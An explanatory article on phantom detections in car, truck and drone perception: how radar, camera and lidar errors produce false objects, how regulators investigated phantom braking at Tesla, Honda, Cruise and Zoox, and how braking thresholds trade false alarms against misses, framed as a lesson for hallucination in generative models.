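# Phantom detections in driving and drone perception, and what they teach about confident errors in generative models

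## How a perception system reports an object, and why some are not there

A phantom detection is an object that a perception system reports but that does not exist. The perception system of a car, truck or drone consists of its sensors and the software that turns their signals into a list of surrounding objects, each with a position, a speed and usually a type, such as car or pedestrian. Other software uses this list to steer and brake. When the list includes an object that does not exist, a car may brake hard on an empty road, which drivers call phantom braking, and a drone may swerve around nothing. Generative models, the systems behind chatbots, make a comparable error when they present a false or unsupported statement as fact, which researchers call hallucination. To prevent phantom detections, engineers have tried extra sensors, backup systems and estimates of uncertainty, and some of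 these ideas have counterparts for generative models. Whether the counterparts work depends partly on how each kind of system produces its output, and in a vehicle that process can be followed step by step.

Some phantoms recur at a fixed place. Daimler Truck North America's *Detroit Assurance Kentucky Interstate 71 Road Hazard* (2025), a letter to truck owners, describes one on an overpass near Louisville, where the interstate crosses Moser Farm Road. Trucks with Detroit Assurance, the company's driver-assistance package, may register a hazard there and brake by themselves. The problem affects only southbound traffic, because the northbound overpass lacks the feature that interferes with the system. Daimler recommended avoiding the overpass. It told drivers who used it anyway that the far-right lane was probably the safest, and that in the other lanes they had to be ready to override the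 brakes. The company asked the state's transportation authority to deal with the feature. After sending engineers to the site, Daimler concluded that the problem was probably not unique to its system.

Daimler did not name the sensor responsible. The newest version of the package combines five radars and one camera, according to Daimler Truck North America's *Freightliner Expands Detroit Assurance Safety Features* (2026), though the trucks in the letter may carry earlier versions. With any of these sensors, a phantom must pass through much the same stages before the truck brakes. A signal returns from something on the overpass. Software groups it with neighbouring signals into an object and assigns it a position in the truck's lane and a speed of zero. New signals arrive many times a second, and the software keeps the object on its list of objects. Because the truck is approaching this supposed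 obstacle at its full road speed, the predicted time to impact soon falls below a limit, and the system responds. *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026), a letter to Daimler from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists the levels of response as a light or sound warning, partial braking and full braking.

The driver can see that the lane is clear and may be able to cancel the braking. Many systems let the driver override them with the accelerator or the steering wheel (Mihalascu, *How Does Automatic Emergency Braking Know When To Stop?*). NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) records Daimler's statement to the regulator that the vast majority of false activations are very short and slow the truck by about five miles per hour. It also counts 347 reports that may relate to the problem, including 24 reports of a crash.

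### What each sensor measures

A camera records how much light of each colour arrives from each direction. Its very fine angular detail makes it the best of the common sensors for telling a cyclist from a signpost, but it does not record distance. In a single camera's image, an object of height H at distance Z is h = fH/Z pixels tall, where f is a constant of the camera. A 1.8-metre person 20 metres away is therefore exactly as tall in the image as a 0.9-metre picture of a person 10 metres away. Only h can be measured from the image, so to get Z, software has to recognise the object and assume a typical height, find the point where the object seems to touch the road, or compare images as the vehicle moves.

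Radar sends out radio waves and measures distance from the time their echoes take to return, and closing speed from the shift in the echoes' frequency. Both measurements are direct and work in the dark. Radar measures direction much less precisely. An automotive radar estimates angles by comparing the echo across a small set of antennas, and if these form a horizontal row, they give almost no information about height. *Ghost Points Matter* (2025), on detecting vehicles in tunnels, uses a radar of this kind, which produces points on a flat map without heights. The strength of an echo is also a poor guide to size because it depends heavily on material and shape. A small piece of metal at the right angle can return more energy than a pedestrian. Software must therefore infer what the object is, and often whether it stands on the road, lies flat on it or hangs above it.

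Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, as radar does with radio waves, but at far finer angular resolution. The distance is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the time between the pulse and its return; dividing by two accounts for the journey out and back. *Ghost-FWL* (Ikeda, Hara and colleagues, 2026) uses a sensor that sorts the returning light into 700 time slots of about one nanosecond. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so each slot covers about 15 centimetres of distance, and all 700 cover about 105 metres. Lidar output is usually a three-dimensional cloud of points, which software searches for the shapes of cars and people. The distance formula is correct only if the pulse went straight to the object and straight back.

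An entry such as "car, 40 metres ahead, in this lane" always contains some inference. That inference can produce a phantom even when every sensor works as designed.

### From signal to brake command

The first piece of software is the detector, usually a neural network trained on many images or point clouds in which people have marked the objects. For each new frame, it outputs a set of boxes, each with a class, such as car or pedestrian, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. In one common design, the network computes a number z for every candidate box and class and converts it into a score with the function s = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a z of 3 gives about 0.95, and a z of −3 gives about 0.05.

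A detector tends to produce many overlapping boxes for a single real car, and the next step removes the duplicates. The standard procedure, non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. If three boxes with scores of 0.92, 0.85 and 0.60 lie over the same car, only the first is kept. Some newer detectors learn to give one box per object and skip this step. Non-maximum suppression compares boxes only with one another, so it keeps a phantom on an otherwise empty patch of road, where no other box overlaps it.

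The system then discards every box whose score falls below a threshold, for instance 0.5. Where to set the threshold depends on how many missed objects are acceptable to avoid one false alarm. A tracker links the surviving detections from frame to frame, works out how each object is moving, and in many systems also maintains an existence probability, the estimated probability that the tracked object is real. Taş and Stiller (2020), in *Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving*, note that the existence probability of a doubtful object may fall to zero over the next few updates, typically in less than half a second. A car at 65 miles per hour travels about 15 metres in half a second, but if it reacts without waiting, it may brake for a phantom. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*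 (2025) reports emergency braking in 41.8 percent of simulated highway runs with deliberately inserted phantoms, mostly for phantoms that lasted less than 0.3 seconds.

When a vehicle has several kinds of sensor, sensor fusion combines their data into one estimate. Depending on the design, this happens before, during or after tracking. If the camera detects a vehicle ahead and the radar data confirm its distance and closing speed, the entry for that vehicle becomes more reliable, as Mihalascu explains. When the sensors disagree, the result depends on whether the engineers chose beforehand to risk a false object or a missed one. Taş and Stiller observe that fusion produces false objects more often than it loses real ones, because its designers want to avoid the severe consequences of a miss.

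The planner, the last stage, takes the object list, predicts how each object will move, and sets the vehicle's path and speed. According to Taş and Stiller, the planners of 2020 treated all listed objects alike, so a doubtful object caused the same braking or swerving as a certain one. They proposed computing two plans that share their opening stretch, one that drives on as if the road were clear and one that yields to the object. The object's existence probability determines how much the shared stretch favours each plan. The vehicle therefore slows a little for a doubtful object and brakes harder if later frames confirm it. Taş and Stiller described the method mathematically and reported no road trial. Because the method requires the vehicle to always be able to stop short of the object, whatever its existence probability, a phantom that appears inside the stopping distance still causes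 an emergency manoeuvre.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a detector reports 100 objects during a test drive, of which 90 exist, and misses another 30 that exist.

| | Object exists | No object there |
|---|---|---|
| Detector reports an object | 90 true positives | 10 false positives |
| Detector reports nothing | 30 false negatives | no meaningful count |

The ten phantom detections are false positives, or false alarms. The 30 objects without a report are false negatives, or misses. Precision is the share of reports that are right, here 90 out of 100, or 0.90. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports, here 90 out of 120, or 0.75. A higher threshold might remove eight of the phantoms and 20 of the correct reports, which would raise precision to 0.97 (70 of 72) and lower recall to 0.58 (70 of 120). The last cell is empty because nobody can count the places where a detector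 rightly reported nothing.

Researchers who study braking fill the empty true-negative cell by counting whole runs. A run is a true negative if nothing called for braking and the vehicle did not brake. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes simulations of a last-resort brake that generally waits for several consecutive scans before it commands a stop. With traffic crossing the vehicle's path, it braked falsely in 799 of 71,497 harmless runs (1.1 percent) and braked in 26,276 of the 34,663 runs with an avoidable collision (a recall of 76 percent). The researchers accept those misses because they expect the main driving system to deal first with any crossing vehicle that stays visible for several scans. In separate runs with a braking vehicle ahead, the last-resort brake missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. It also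 braked in four of the 18 harmless runs in that set, but 18 runs are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) made nearly the opposite trade-off. In simulation, an early version of its brake triggered at least one second before impact in 38 of 41 frontal collisions, a recall of 93 percent. It also triggered in 29 of 46 runs with no collision to prevent. The team had entered a driving challenge that does not penalise a car for being hit from behind and gives full marks for progress at 80 percent of the reference distance. Those rules favour heavy braking, which would not be worthwhile on a public road, where the main danger of braking unnecessarily is a rear-end crash.

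### Time to collision, and two reasons to brake

A reported object leads to emergency braking only if a collision appears close. The usual measure is time to collision, the time left before impact if both parties keep their present motion. With a gap L, a following vehicle at speed V1 and a leading vehicle at speed V2, it equals L/(V1 − V2). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* uses the same relation to set up its tests, which begin five seconds before impact. For a car at 80 km/h, five seconds correspond to a gap of 83 metres if the vehicle ahead is moving at 20 km/h and 111 metres if the object ahead is stationary. Phantoms from bridges, plates and other fixtures are stationary, so the vehicle closes on them at its full speed, and the time to collision is shorter than it would be behind moving traffic at the same gap.

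If a car brakes only when the time to collision falls below a short limit, a phantom has more time to disappear, but the car has less time to stop for a real car ahead. *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025) tested a braking system that also uses radio messages between vehicles. With a limit of 1.5 seconds, the limit was the leading reason crashes still happened, at 30.8 percent, well above its share with a limit of 2 seconds.

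Phantom braking can come from automatic emergency braking (AEB) or from adaptive cruise control, which are separate systems. The Code of Federal Regulations defines an AEB system as one that detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes to avoid or soften it. AEB runs in the background and should brake rarely but hard. Adaptive cruise control works only while the driver has it switched on. It controls the engine and brakes to follow a vehicle at a preset gap, so slowing down is part of its routine work. A phantom can trigger cruise-control braking more easily because it only has to resemble a slower vehicle in the lane, not an imminent collision. The best-known phantom-braking complaints, about Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y, concern cruise control. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) calls the alleged defect "separate and distinct" from AEB. Drivers typically described losing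 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds at highway speed, whereas an AEB intervention in those cars comes with audible and visual collision warnings.

A car can also brake unnecessarily when there is no phantom on its object list. Hyundai recalled about 421,000 vehicles in May 2026 because the front camera's software reacted too early to real obstacles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026) attributes this to conservative tuning and mentions 376 reports, four of them of rear-end crashes. Justified and unnecessary braking are difficult to tell apart afterwards, because nobody can observe whether the car would have crashed without braking. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) reports that test engineers often rely on human judgment to separate justified interventions from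 false ones. Automatic emergency braking has been compulsory in newly registered cars in the European Union since July 2024, so even a rare false activation can now occur in a very large number of vehicles.

### Accidental causes in radar

Radar's classic weakness is poor height resolution. For a radar one metre above the road, the underside of a bridge with five metres of clearance is only about 1.5 degrees above the horizontal at 150 metres, and less than 4 degrees at 60 metres. A truck at 65 miles per hour covers those last 60 metres in about two seconds. If the radar cannot separate angles that small, a strong echo from the bridge looks the same in the data as one from a stopped vehicle. Trucking Dive reported that some drivers of Freightliner trucks, one of Daimler's brands, described false braking as they approached bridges and overhead signs. These accounts do not establish which sensor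 failed.

Steel plates in the road cause the same problem. Before NHTSA opened its first investigation of the Freightliner trucks, its research centre drove one towards a steel trench plate, the kind road crews lay over excavations. The truck braked hard when it detected the plate, according to NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2023). Daimler objected that the plate was not representative of real-world driving. But the federal standard for light vehicles describes such plates as a frequent part of road construction, and it requires a false-activation test with a plate 2.4 by 3.7 metres and 25 millimetres thick. Automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g of deceleration (a quarter of the acceleration of gravity) to that from the driver's own braking. The rule applies to most manufacturers from September 2029 and does not cover heavy trucks. The test track also cannot have a bridge,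 gantry or sign over it, so a car can pass without being tested in the situation that the truck drivers complained about.

Errors in horizontal angle put real objects into the wrong lane. An error of only two degrees moves an object 100 metres ahead sideways by 3.5 metres, about the width of a lane. Ford recalled 2015 F-150 pickups because their cruise-control radar could place a large, highly reflective truck in the pickup's own lane as the pickup passed it. Work Truck reported that the F-150 might then brake until the truck no longer appeared to be in its lane. Ford knew of one accident, without injuries, that might be related. Faulty mounting has a similar effect. Transport Canada published a recall of 2023 Ford Escapes because the factory may have misaligned the radar, so the adaptive cruise control could falsely detect an obstacle and slow or stop the car.

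Radar also produces ghosts, copies of a real object in a place where there is nothing. They arise when the radio wave bounces off another surface on its way to or from the object. If the wave bounces off a guardrail, reaches a car and returns directly to the radar, the echo arrives from the car's true direction but has traveled farther than a direct echo, so a second car appears behind the first. If the wave takes the same route in reverse, the copy appears in the guardrail's direction. *RISE* (2025), which uses a fixed radar to map rooms, analyzes four such paths with two or three bounces and ignores longer ones because the echo weakens rapidly with each further bounce. The direct path is always the shortest, so for a single person in a room, the researchers can pick the nearest of the strong echoes as the real one. That rule is of little use on a road with many vehicles, where a more distant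 echo may well be another car.

*Target Induced Angle Grid Regularized Estimation for Ghost Identification in Automotive Radar* (Kweon and Monga, 2026) uses a different clue: the angles at which a wave leaves and returns to the radar. These match for a direct echo but can differ when the wave takes a detour. An earlier method based on this mismatch works less well when the echo is weak against the background noise. Kweon and Monga added a mathematical constraint that reflects how detours behave physically, and in numerical experiments the estimates improved most where the signal was weak. The clue cannot reveal every ghost, because a wave that bounces off the same guardrail on its way out and back leaves and returns at the same angle. Tunnels are even harder because the walls and ceiling all reflect. *Ghost Points Matter* shows that vehicles in different positions can produce a ghost at the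 same spot, so its method needs outside knowledge, chiefly that cars drive on the ground, to locate the real vehicle.

### Accidental causes in cameras and lidar

Most camera phantoms arise when the system infers a three-dimensional scene from a flat image. A life-size photograph of a pedestrian on the back of a bus contains nearly all the visual features a detector uses to recognise a pedestrian. The photograph's flatness and the bus around it distinguish it from a real person, but a detector working on single images may not take either into account. Shadows can also create dark, sharp-edged shapes on the road that resemble the base of an object. In the Tesla investigation, many complaints mentioned sunny conditions with shadows on the roadway. NHTSA also found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data aligned with the company's move in mid-2021 from combined radar and cameras to cameras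 alone. Both observations are consistent with a camera problem, but they don't establish that there was one. The complaints are also limited as evidence because the drivers could see the shadows but not the software's list of detected objects.

Inspection of the runs in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* showed that most false braking involved cars parked along the kerb. The detector drew an upright rectangle around each car in the image. When a car was seen at an angle, the rectangle's bottom corners stuck out sideways beyond the wheels. When the software projected those corners onto the road, they landed inside the 3.2-metre-wide corridor that the vehicle was about to drive through. The detector had correctly found a car, but the software treated the box in the image as the car's outline on the ground, which put a phantom piece of the car in the lane.

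Glass and shiny surfaces create ghost detections in lidar, as guardrails do in radar. A pulse hits a window, bounces to another object and returns by the same route. The sensor registers only the direction it fired in and the total travel time, so it places the point behind the glass, where there may be nothing. Ikeda and colleagues point out that better hardware has made this worse, because a more sensitive sensor reaches farther but also picks up more of the weak, indirect returns. Ordinary lidar units output finished points and discard the rest of the signal, so the researchers tapped the electronics of theirs to recover the full record of returning light over time. They sorted its peaks into real objects, glass, ghosts and noise across 24,412 frames from ten places, then trained a network to recognise the ghosts. Removing these before object detection cut the false positives they cause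 by a factor of 50. The ten places include offices, a gymnasium and glass-fronted buildings, with the glass 3 to 20 metres from the sensor, so the figure applies to surroundings full of reflections and would mean much less on an open motorway.

Rain, dust and exhaust cause a different problem because the lidar pulse does hit something. Each droplet or particle reflects a little light, and a dense cloud of them, such as the plume behind a tailpipe on a cold morning, can return a compact cluster of points at about the height of a car. The measured distances are correct, but the system is wrong to treat the cluster as a solid obstacle. The full light record can help here too, and Ikeda and colleagues cite earlier work that used it to remove noise in fog.

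All three sensors share one cause of phantoms when a learned detector processes their data. The function that turns z into a score returns a value for every input. Training raises z for objects that people have marked and lowers it for the background in the same images, but barely constrains it for anything unlike either. In another common design, the scores of all classes, including background, must add up to 1, even for an input that resembles none of them. A strange pattern of glare, or road equipment that never appeared in the training data, may therefore score 0.05 or 0.95. Engineers cannot tell from the score whether it is based on thousands of similar examples or none, and they have to check separately whether scores match how often detections are right, a property called calibration. Raising the threshold removes only the phantoms with low scores.

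## Phantom braking on public roads

Most public evidence about phantom braking in the United States begins with a driver's complaint to NHTSA. The agency's Office of Defects Investigation looks for clusters of similar complaints. When it finds one, it may open a preliminary evaluation and ask the manufacturer for its records. It can then close the case or upgrade it to an engineering analysis, which is required before the agency can demand a recall (Carrier Management, 2024). About half of all investigations end in a recall, according to RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, a copy of the agency's case list. NHTSA has to decide whether a vehicle endangers people, which it can do without establishing why the software reported an obstacle, and its published papers on phantom braking contain little about the reason.

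### Tesla's cruise control

NHTSA opened its Tesla inquiry, PE22002, on 16 February 2022 and closed it on 29 June 2026. The inquiry covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. It concerned braking with adaptive cruise control engaged, either alone or as part of Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more extensive driver-assistance packages. Complaints had begun to climb in November 2021, a few months after Tesla stopped using radar. NHTSA had 99 complaints by the end of that year and 314 when it opened the inquiry. By the time it closed the inquiry, it had 1,182, and Tesla's own records contained 25,731 reports.

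The cars typically lost 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds, which could be mild or violent. Losing 10 miles per hour over three seconds is a deceleration of about 0.15 g, which passengers would notice but which is common in traffic. Losing 20 in one second is about 0.9 g, close to the limit of tyres on a dry road. NHTSA did not publish how the reports were distributed within this range. Drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not come to a complete stop, and NHTSA identified no collisions.

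In February and March 2022, Tesla released two firmware updates aimed at the software that affects unexpected deceleration. Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates may well have helped, but the timing of the complaints makes this uncertain. Of the 1,182 complaints to NHTSA, 868 arrived after the agency opened its case in February 2022, the month of the first update. Some of these must describe earlier events, and some owners may have installed the updates late. Still, a fix that worked immediately should have produced a sharp drop in 2022, and NHTSA gave no yearly figures for 2022 or 2023 that would show one. Later software, declining news coverage and owners no longer bothering to complain could all have contributed to the low numbers since 2024.

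NHTSA announced the closure on 2 July 2026. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) attributed the decision to a low demonstrated hazard to drivers. In its closing summary, NHTSA argued that the slowdowns had not reduced the distance to the following vehicle enough to lead to a collision. It added that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect exists, and it kept the right to act later. The agency did not reject the drivers' accounts, and said that the complaints it had received and Tesla's own both described cars slowing suddenly at higher speeds with no vehicle or obstacle ahead in the lane.

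### Honda's emergency braking

Honda's case began in the same month as Tesla's but concerns automatic emergency braking (AEB). Honda's Collision Mitigation Braking System combines radar with a camera. It warns the driver by sight and sound before it brakes hard, according to CBT News' *NHTSA investigates over 3 million Honda vehicles after 47 crashes reported*. *Some Honda owners file complaints about brake systems suddenly stopping* reported that NHTSA had 278 complaints at the start, about 2017–2019 CR-Vs and 2018–2019 Accords. Six of those complaints involved a crash with minor injuries.

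In April 2024 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA24002, and extended it to model year 2022, which raised the number of vehicles from about 1.7 million to around 3 million. By then the agency had received 1,294 complaints, of which 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury. After adding reports from Honda and other sources and removing duplicates, NHTSA counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may relate to the problem. AP's *US probe of Hondas that can activate emergency braking for no reason* gives 112 injuries, presumably because one incident can hurt several people. The agency's published summary leaves the total number of reports blank, but Carrier Management puts it at 2,876.

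A second inquiry concerns the Insight, a hybrid car, and the Passport, an SUV. NHTSA opened it in March 2024 with 46 complaints, and it covered 250,712 vehicles, according to Insurance Journal (2024). In January 2025 NHTSA upgraded this inquiry too, as EA25002, and added the 2023 Passport, raising the estimated number of vehicles to 295,125. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) lists 106 complaints to the agency and 412 reports known to Honda. Excluding duplicates, there are 475 reports, three of which allege that the braking caused a crash.

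In both cases, Honda analysed the alleged defect and replied that some customers possibly had an inadequate understanding of the system and its limitations. That is plausible for some of the complaints. A driver who has seen the car ahead turning off, and knows the lane will be clear, may mistake reasonable braking for a malfunction. But many owners told NHTSA that their dealer either could not reproduce the problem or called it normal operation. If braking on an empty road is normal operation, the design is at fault, and a better-informed customer would be in just as much danger from the car behind.

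RecallCheck still listed EA24002 as open in April 2026, two years after the upgrade. Neither Honda inquiry appears to have led to a recall or been publicly closed since then.

### Cruise and Zoox

Two inquiries into automated cars produced much more precise records, because the vehicles log their own driving and their operators must report certain crashes to NHTSA under a 2021 order. The agency began investigating Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, in December 2022, after receiving three reports of rear-end collisions in which a Cruise car braked hard in response to another road user approaching quickly from behind. All three cars had a safety driver on board.

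NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) analyses 7,632 occasions on which the Cruise software commanded hard braking. NHTSA selected the events by limits such as the rate of deceleration, regardless of whether the braking was appropriate, so the total would include any emergency stop that saved a pedestrian. The agency concluded that Cruise vehicles had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user, a category that includes pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The inquiry also covered incidents in which Cruise cars stopped and stayed there, none of which led to a crash or an injury.

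In August 2024 Cruise recalled the software in all 1,194 of its cars. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) lists three possible causes of unexpected braking: the software wrongly predicted the path of a road user close behind, the sensors lost precision because that road user was so close, or the software reacted wrongly to a supposed risk ahead. The road user in the first two cases was real. Only the third could involve an object that did not exist, and Cruise did not specify whether it ever had. Drivers behind a Cruise car would have called all of this phantom braking, though much of it began with a correct detection and a bad prediction.

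The Zoox case is similar. NHTSA opened its inquiry into Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, in May 2024, after two motorcycles had run into the back of Zoox test cars within five days. Zoox described both crashes in its recall documents. In Las Vegas, the software braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside just as a motorcyclist accelerated, apparently to overtake. In San Francisco, a motorcycle riding between lanes came up quickly and crossed behind the car from left to right, and the software wrongly predicted a collision. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24015-1* likewise attributes the braking in both incidents to another road user. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) raises the count to four collisions, all with vulnerable road users, three of whom were injured. One of the four did not meet the criteria for mandatory reporting, so even this better system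 would have missed it if NHTSA had not asked for more data.

Cruise and Zoox had both updated their software before they filed recalls, and neither accepted that there was a defect. Cruise had given NHTSA data indicating that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do. It disagreed with the agency's conclusion but filed the recall "in the interest of resolving" the case. Zoox argued that the situations were rare and the consequences minor, and reported no further occurrence after April 2024. A recall therefore does not prove that the manufacturer and the regulator agree on a defect. Tesla had also changed its software, and NHTSA closed that case without asking for a recall, which does not prove that the vehicles are sound. The most obvious difference between the cases is that Cruise and Zoox cars had been in crashes that hurt people.

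### The French complaints

In the summer of 2026, eleven drivers in France brought a group action over phantom braking before the judicial court in Aix-en-Provence, according to Caradisiac's *Freinage fantôme* (2026). *Drivers in France take legal action over ‘phantom braking’* (Topalidou, 2026) reports that their legal complaint alleged that their cars, all with AEB, had suddenly stopped without warning. One driver described a sudden stop on the motorway at 100 km/h. The Transport Ministry was looking into possible software or sensor faults. By September, a motorists' association, the Ligue de Défense des Conducteurs, was complaining that the government had responded too slowly to the growing number of accounts (Breizh-Info, *Freinages fantômes*, 2026).

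Eleven plaintiffs cannot show how common the problem is, and their allegations have not yet been tested. The case could still produce useful evidence if the court has experts examine the cars, because they might link a particular stop to a particular sensor or piece of software, which NHTSA's published summaries seldom do.

### What complaint counts can show

The American inquiries are hard to compare, partly because NHTSA did not count the same thing in each.

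| Vehicles | System | Number of vehicles | What NHTSA counted | Crashes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3, Model Y | Adaptive cruise control | 695,000 | 25,900 reports | None identified | Closed June 2026, no recall |
| Honda CR-V, Accord | AEB | About 3 million | 2,876 reports, one per vehicle | 47 | Open in April 2026 |
| Honda Insight, Passport | AEB | 295,125 | 475 reports, one per vehicle | 3 | Upgraded January 2025 |
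| Cruise | Automated driving | 1,194 | 7,632 hard-braking events, justified or not | 10 | Recall, August 2024 |
| Zoox | Automated driving | 258 | 4 collisions | 4 | Recall, March 2025 |

Tesla's 25,900 combines complaints to NHTSA with Tesla's own reports, excluding 1,013 duplicates. One owner may have sent in several reports, so the total can't be used to work out what share of the cars had the problem. The same table in NHTSA's closing summary lists 3,547 distinct vehicle identification numbers, an average of about seven reports per car if that figure covers all the reports. Honda's totals already exclude repeat reports about the same vehicle, so 3,547 is probably the better number to compare with Honda's 2,876.

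Tesla held about 22 reports for every complaint that reached NHTSA, whereas Honda held about four in the Insight and Passport case. Tesla owners may have had more to complain about, or they may just have found it easier to report problems to the company.

Publicity raises the counts further. Complaints about Tesla more than tripled in the six and a half weeks before the inquiry opened, and NHTSA observed that they coincided with an earlier recall, the opening of the inquiry and media reports. Drivers who might have dismissed a sudden slowdown as an oddity of the car learn from news of an investigation what to call it and where to report it. The Honda complaints rose from 278 to 1,294 in a little over two years, but NHTSA also extended the inquiry to newer cars during that time, so the increase is almost no evidence that the system was getting worse.

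Calculating a rate of false braking requires knowing how far the cars have driven. If two models each attract 1,000 complaints, but owners of the first have driven one billion miles and owners of the second ten billion, the first has ten times as many complaints per mile. For AEB, the relevant distance is nearly all the miles a car drives. For cruise control, it is only the miles driven with the system on, which an outsider cannot work out from sales or mileage figures. None of NHTSA's summaries includes a distance. Cruise compared its braking rate with human drivers', but its recall report contains neither rate, so readers cannot check the claim. Complaint counts will also grow as more cars have the technology, even if each car brakes falsely less often.

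A driver cannot see what the system detected, which is the most serious gap for anyone trying to understand phantom detections. In a typical complaint, an email in NHTSA's *Honda brake issue* (2024), the owner of a 2022 Insight describes the car braking by itself with nobody close to it. The owner can reliably report that the road was empty, but cannot know which sensor or piece of software went wrong and cannot always tell which system braked.

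NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA24002-01* (2024), a letter to Honda, shows what the agency thought it needed to fill the gap. By then it had 1,397 reports. For each incident, it asked for the location, the speed limit and any roadway features, such as overpasses and construction plates. It also asked for the car's stored data for the braking event closest to the incident, including the speed at the start and end, how long and how hard the car braked, and which system gave the command. NHTSA also asked how the system identifies and handles false targets, whether other cars' radars can interfere with it, and what false positive rate Honda required. Finally, it requested the system's receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of real hazards detected against the share of false alarms as the threshold changes. With those answers, an engineer could begin to separate phantom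 detections from late braking for real objects, which can't be done from complaints alone, however many there are.

Complaints are still useful as a warning. The 99 that NHTSA had received about Tesla by the end of 2021 were enough to reveal a pattern, and the repeated mentions of shadows gave engineers a place to start. If enough drivers give the location, complaints can also identify a place where phantom braking recurs, like the overpass in Kentucky.

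### Why Honda's record has crashes and Tesla's has none

Fleet size does not explain the difference. If Teslas had crashed at the same rate per vehicle as the CR-Vs and Accords, NHTSA would have expected about 11 crashes among 695,000 cars, or seven at the rate of the Insight and Passport. If the expected number is 11 and crashes are independent, the chance of seeing none is only about one in 50,000. This calculation is rough, because the cars differ in age and mileage and the Honda crashes are allegations, but it makes luck a poor explanation.

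Under-reporting is not a convincing explanation either. People are more likely to complain about a crash than a fright, so crashes should be overrepresented among the reports. Tesla's drivers and the company's own records account for more than 25,000 reports of slowdowns, and it would be strange if the owners who had been hit were the ones who did not report it. Some may never have connected the collision with the braking, especially if the police or an insurer blamed the driver behind. But the same could happen to Honda owners, and the Honda record still includes 47 crashes.

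The amount of speed lost is a better explanation. Suppose two cars are travelling at the same speed when the first one slows down, and the driver behind reacts after a time t and brakes in the same way. Once both have finished braking, the gap between them has shrunk by Δv × t, where Δv is the speed each car has lost. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, losing 20 miles per hour uses up 13 metres of the gap, and a full stop from 65 miles per hour uses up 44 metres. A driver following one second behind at 65 miles per hour has 29 metres, which is enough for the smaller slowdown but far too little for the full stop. Tesla's typical slowdowns ended within three seconds, often because the driver pressed the accelerator, and the cars did not stop. AEB is designed to remove as much speed as possible before an impact, so a false activation that runs to completion can be much more dangerous.

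It is not publicly known whether Honda's false activations run to completion. Daimler's trucks give a reason not to assume that they do, because some reports mentioned a crash even though Daimler said nearly all false activations were slight. By the same formula, the five miles per hour that a truck typically lost would shorten the gap to the vehicle behind by little more than three metres. Perhaps the crashes came from the small minority of longer activations, or the drivers behind were very close or not paying attention, or some of the braking attributed to the system had another cause.

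The driver's chance to intervene may also differ between cruise control and AEB. With cruise control on, the driver's right foot is usually off the accelerator, so pressing the pedal clearly signals that the driver wants to keep going. AEB often activates while the driver is already pressing the pedal, so the system has to distinguish a deliberate override from a failure to notice the danger. NHTSA asked Honda whether a driver must release the accelerator completely before pressing it can cancel the braking. If so, a startled driver who only pushes harder would not cancel it.

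The danger of phantom braking also depends on the traffic behind the car. Many of the Tesla complaints came from higher-speed roads, where drivers tend to use cruise control and any following car may be some way back. AEB also operates in dense queues, where gaps are often shorter than one second. The Cruise and Zoox crashes show that a little braking may be enough to cause a collision when someone behind is already close and approaching. The formula above assumes that both vehicles start at the same speed, but a motorcycle accelerating to overtake is closing the gap even before the car brakes. Caradisiac's *Les freinages fantômes* (2026) describes motorcyclists as especially at risk from false emergency braking, and all four of the Zoox collisions involved a vulnerable road user.

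Finally, some of Honda's 47 crashes may have been wrongly attributed to phantom braking. When AEB brakes just before a collision, the driver may blame the braking, though the system may have been reacting correctly to a hazard the driver overlooked. NHTSA's wording, that the crashes "may relate" to the alleged defect, allows for this. But all 47 would have to be such mistakes to bring the count to zero, so the differences in speed lost and in the traffic behind probably explain more of the contrast. The stored braking events could test that. If the Hondas in the crash reports had lost only 10 or 20 miles per hour, the traffic behind them would have to be the main explanation.

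## Where to set the threshold between false alarms and misses

Honda could end false emergency braking by removing automatic braking from its cars, but the cars would then hit more vehicles ahead of them. Any automatic braking system involves this trade-off, so its designers need a rule for how doubtful an obstacle must be before the car ignores it.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that a reported obstacle is real and calls for braking. Let C_F be the cost of a false alarm, which covers everything that can follow from braking for nothing, and C_M the cost of a miss, which covers everything that can follow from not braking for a real obstacle. If the car brakes, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C_F. If it drives on, the expected cost is pC_M. Braking is the cheaper choice when

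pC_M > (1 − p)C_F,

which rearranges to

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

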